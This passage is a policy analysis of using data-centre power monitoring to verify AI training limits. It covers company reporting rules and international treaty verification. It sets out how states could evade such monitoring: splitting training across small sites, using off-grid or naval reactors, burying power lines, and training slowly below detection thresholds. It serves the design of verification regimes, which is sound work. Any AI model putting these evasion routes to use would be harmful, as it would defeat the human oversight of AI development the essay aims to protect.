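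Companies currently disclose very little about how much electricity their AI data centres use. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 large operators of AI data centres, which found that only Google revealed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the business. Amazon's total could include its warehouses and grocery stores. The lack of data also explains why respectable estimates of inference's share range from a third to nine tenths.

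The law would also have to define whether energy used to generate text during reinforcement learning counts as training or inference. The European rules on compute offer a starting point, because they count the generation of private training data as training. If an energy rule didn't do the same, a developer could report much of a run's energy as inference without changing anything at the site.

The strongest objection is confidentiality. A competitor who saw a monthly figure for training energy could tell when a company had started a large run and roughly how big it was. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that companies withhold data-centre electricity figures because they consider them proprietary. Maksimov replies that the EIA could combine and anonymise the reports before publishing anything.

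National averages would suit grid research, but an AI regulator can't apply a threshold to them. It would need the figures for each site, and rules that let the energy agency share them and that punish leaks. Sharing them could make companies less candid with the energy agency, particularly if the figures could lead to fines. The EU faces the same choice, because its energy database already holds site-level reports that the public can't see. Opening them to the AI Office would probably be easier than creating a new register, though the reports would need an entry for training.

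The cost objection is stronger for small operators than for large ones. At the prices Epoch AI reports, a site with 50 MW of IT power costs about $1.9 billion to build and equip, so a few more meters would hardly affect its budget. Meters alone can't separate two jobs that use the same chips at different times, but the operator's scheduling software already records which job ran where. The operator could divide the metered energy in proportion to chip-hours, though with some error, because training usually draws more power than inference.

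A 500 kW site would have to set up the same system as a 50 MW site, though it is very unlikely to host a frontier run. A rule could require the split only from operators above 10 MW and let smaller ones report just the simple totals that European operators already report. The rule would need to add up each company's sites, or a developer could avoid reporting by renting many small ones.

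## Power monitoring in proposed international agreements

A government can by law require data centres in its own country to share their meter readings, but not those in a rival state. Several groups have proposed agreements under which countries such as the United States and China would limit AI training, and most would check compliance partly by monitoring power use. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that five use power monitoring to look for hidden computing and six use satellites.

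That count leaves out proposals to monitor power at sites a country has declared, so it excludes Baker and colleagues, who would put power meters inside declared data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, appears in the comparison under both uses. The five include Scher and Thiergart (2024), although they doubt that power monitoring would find much. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they argue that a state could probably run secret data centres too small to stand out by their power use.

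### When the other side may be cheating

Epoch AI's estimates of site power are too high in some places and too low in others, so some of the errors cancel in a total. They cancel less if someone is trying to mislead the analyst, because a state that wants to hide a training run can study how outsiders find data centres and build the kind they are worst at finding. If a method spots 95% of large sites, the missing 5% is a small correction to a market forecast, but a treaty violator could deliberately build sites like the ones it misses.

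Cost also deters a state less than it deters a company. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, split among 20 sites of 5,000 each. They think a determined state would pay for the split even if it made training 30% more expensive.

The monitoring state also needs a way to get the readings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes energy monitoring as a "national technical means", a method a state can use without the other side's permission. It suggests obtaining grid data through espionage or measuring grid activity with devices. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, think power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against an adversary. Espionage might remove the need for that cooperation, but a treaty can't guarantee that it will succeed.

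National technical means have a good record in arms control. They were the only form of verification in the first few nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) takes this as a sign that states are relatively open to them, but its examples are satellites, radar and sensors that detect nuclear tests. States may be less tolerant of a foreign agency hacking into a grid operator's computers, because an intruder who can read the meters may also be able to cut the power.

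Parties to an agreement could exchange electricity data. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), assumes that this would be easier than sharing other intelligence because electricity data is generally less sensitive. The figures would still come from the state under suspicion, so the other side would need some way to check them.

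### Looking for undeclared sites

The draft treaty relies partly on power lines to detect data centres. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible in satellite images too. Inspectors could then visit any site with an unexplained power supply. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might even visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

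Power monitoring would therefore identify suspected sites, and inspectors would have to find out what was inside them. Under the draft, a council that initially consists of the United States and China approves inspections of these sites, so a suspicious power reading might not be enough to trigger one.

Scher and colleagues rate each detection method by site size. The table gives their ratings for power monitoring in international checks, and the time a site of each size would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for one training run. The times are based on 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed. The IT power is calculated with the conversion factors used earlier, and the lower figure is for GB200 servers and the higher one for H100s.

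| H100-equivalents | IT power | Rating of power monitoring | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 83–145 MW | Very useful | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 8–15 MW | Very useful | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.8–1.5 MW | No use listed | 12 days |
| 100 | 83–145 kW | No use listed | 117 days |
| 16 | 13–23 kW | No use listed | 2 years |

Someone with a hidden site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could therefore break the agreement in less than two weeks, and power monitoring would probably not find the site. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory, even at the two largest sizes, presumably because the government has better tools, such as the right to send inspectors.

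Even some sites with thousands of chips may escape notice. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, similar to the power used by 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that around 500 existing data centres have more than 10 MW, enough to supply such a cluster. A state could also use its own generators. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly arrange a few hundred megawatts for a divided training run, though not easily.

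Wasil and colleagues add that a violator could put the data centre inside a power plant, where its electricity would not pass through a customer's meter. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a relatively simple way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. Their view may be too pessimistic for the largest sites, since outsiders can look for gas turbines. A reactor already on a naval base would be harder to recognise as an AI company's power supply.

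Searching by power draw would also lead inspectors to many data centres that are not used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to uses other than AI. Some of these sites run classified government networks, which no state would readily open to a rival. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory, although they also recommend monitoring data-centre construction.

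Chip records can also give a rough idea of how large a hidden site could be. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million H100-equivalents would have no known owner after investigators had traced as many chips as they could to the companies that own them. In GB200 servers, a million H100-equivalents would need as much power as the whole Stargate Abilene site. They could also fit into just over 80 sites of 10 MW each, so inspectors couldn't tell from the chip count alone whether to look for one huge site or many small ones. A state could hide more than a million if the owners helped, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is.

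If the agreement kept all newly made chips under control, the stock of hidden chips couldn't grow, so the search for undeclared sites would matter most when the agreement began. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, and their power records from before that deadline could show which large sites were already running.

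Wasil and colleagues don't expect power monitoring to find small violations, so they want states to combine it with customs records, satellite images, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They compare these methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. This works only if no single trick defeats several methods at once. A data centre in an underground naval base might escape both satellites and utility records, but its operator would still have to buy chips and employ staff, which other methods might detect.

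### Checking declared sites

At a declared site, inspectors already know where the chips are and can fit their own meters, but they need to find out whether the chips are doing only permitted work. The draft treaty's checks include power, heat and network measurements, on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and repeat runs of declared work.

Scher and colleagues see a precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty let inspectors stand outside former missile factories and weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They could X-ray some of these vehicles, but they couldn't enter the factories. A power meter outside a data centre would similarly measure the electricity entering the site while keeping what is inside private.

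The comparison fails because banned training has no fixed signature like a banned missile's known size and weight, and permitted inference may use the same chips and the same amount of energy. Scher and colleagues therefore expect measurements from outside a data centre to provide clues, but think reasonable assurance would also need some of the more intrusive checks.

Power draw could be a much clearer signal when the chips are supposed to be off. If inspectors can't verify what a site's chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. Even an idle server draws some power, so a meter on every cable into the hall could detect chips that someone had turned back on, provided nobody had brought in another supply.

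For chips that are running, Baker and colleagues propose what they call compute accounting:

1. The operator declares the jobs that its chips have run.
2. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of those jobs on computers that both sides trust, to check that the declarations are true.
3. Sensors at the site, including power meters, provide an estimate of how much work the chips did in total.
4. Inspectors compare this estimate with the declared jobs and look for work that is missing from the declarations.

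Undeclared work could show up as declared jobs taking longer than they should, chips using more energy than those jobs needed, or a detailed pattern of power use that doesn't match the jobs. The repeat runs are essential because a meter can't show whether the operator has described a job honestly. Neither metering nor repeat runs would reveal chips at another site, so Baker and colleagues add checks on who holds each chip from its manufacture to its destruction.

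Their full plan has six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They want each layer to be able to detect violations on its own. They don't trust the sensors alone because estimating a chip's work from outside is imprecise, and some of the calculations it requires are still unsolved problems. They expect it to suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared computing.

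How much a small share of unmonitored computing capacity matters depends on the agreement's limit. If 1% of the full Abilene site's capacity went unaccounted for and ran at 40% of peak speed, it would perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, in about 35 hours. It would take about four years to reach 10²⁷, the limit in some other proposals. Keeping the error to 1% would be very difficult, since the lowest bound Kimpson and colleagues calculated for undeclared work on a single chip was 5.9% of its capacity, under favourable assumptions.

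Researchers are still working on how to compare declared work with electrical measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200, and a related set of recordings includes training hidden within work declared as inference.

Inspectors might instead use power readings to sort jobs into training and inference. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult against a state trying to disguise its work. The sorting would be easier if the operator briefly let inspectors see its code, because they could then record the power used by known jobs on the same equipment. Baker and colleagues treat this sorting as a supplement, since a rule may allow some training and ban the rest.

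Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the network. For example, inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group only a slow connection to everything outside. That connection could carry a finished model's text output but would be too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run elsewhere. The group's power meter wouldn't reveal whether it was contributing to such a run.

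Both sides would also need to trust the meters. The operator may fear that a foreign device contains hidden spying equipment, while the inspectors may fear that the operator has altered its readings. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, openly published designs, random samples that each side can take apart, sealed cases, and strict limits on how much data a device can send. High precision might require a sensor for every chip, and therefore millions of sensors. One sensor for each 72-chip rack would give less precise estimates, but a million chips would need only about 14,000 sensors.

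None of this equipment is ready for use against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner because they need little new technology, though a state could limit how many people know about a violation.

### Which limits would power help enforce?

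Four of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten set numerical limits: MIRI's draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Above these limits, the proposals would ban some activities and require a licence or monitoring for others.

The table converts the limits into IT power, with GB200 servers using 8-bit arithmetic at the low end and H100s using 16-bit arithmetic at the high end. For limits on total operations, the conversion is based on a 90-day run at 40% of peak speed.

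| Limit | Proposal and rule | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: ban | 130–470 MW |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Aguirre: ban | 42–147 MW |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues: ban | 4–15 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues: ban; Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: licence | 1.3–4.7 MW |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Aguirre: licence | 0.4–1.5 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI: ban | 130–470 kW |
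| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues: licence | 42–147 kW |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | MIRI: ban | 13–47 kW |
| 16 H100-equivalents | MIRI: declared site required | 13–23 kW |
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI: approval and monitoring | 1.3–4.7 kW |

Power draw is useful for searching for violations of only the top two limits. The ban on 10¹⁹ FLOP/s corresponds to around 10 MW, roughly the smallest site that outsiders can reliably find. Below that, power draw doesn't help find hidden sites, though meters could still help inspectors check declared ones. Under the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, inspectors could therefore use power draw to look for some banned activity, but hardly ever for unlicensed activity.

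A violator could get around even the highest limit by training more slowly. A 10 MW site with GB200 servers would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations. Four such sites together could do it in about ten months, or about 13 months if they lost as much efficiency as the earlier DiLoCo estimate suggests. Under an agreement that relied on power, monitors would have to detect at least one of the four sites before the training finished.

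The draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient AI chips and into training methods that work across unmonitored sites, which could make power draw a better proxy for training compute. Without these restrictions, each megawatt would support more operations every year, and splitting a training run across sites would become easier. Scher and colleagues proposed the restrictions to prevent superintelligence and protect verification in general. The restrictions would not remove the efficient chips and distributed methods that already exist.

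Negotiators could instead set limits only where they can detect violations. As Scher and colleagues note, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. A similar AI agreement might ban training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP or more and allow smaller ones, at least until inspectors had better tools.

MIRI chose a much lower limit because nobody knows how much computing is enough to create a dangerous system. It accepts that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters of just over 16 H100s. But 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and MIRI thinks someone might notice a run that long.
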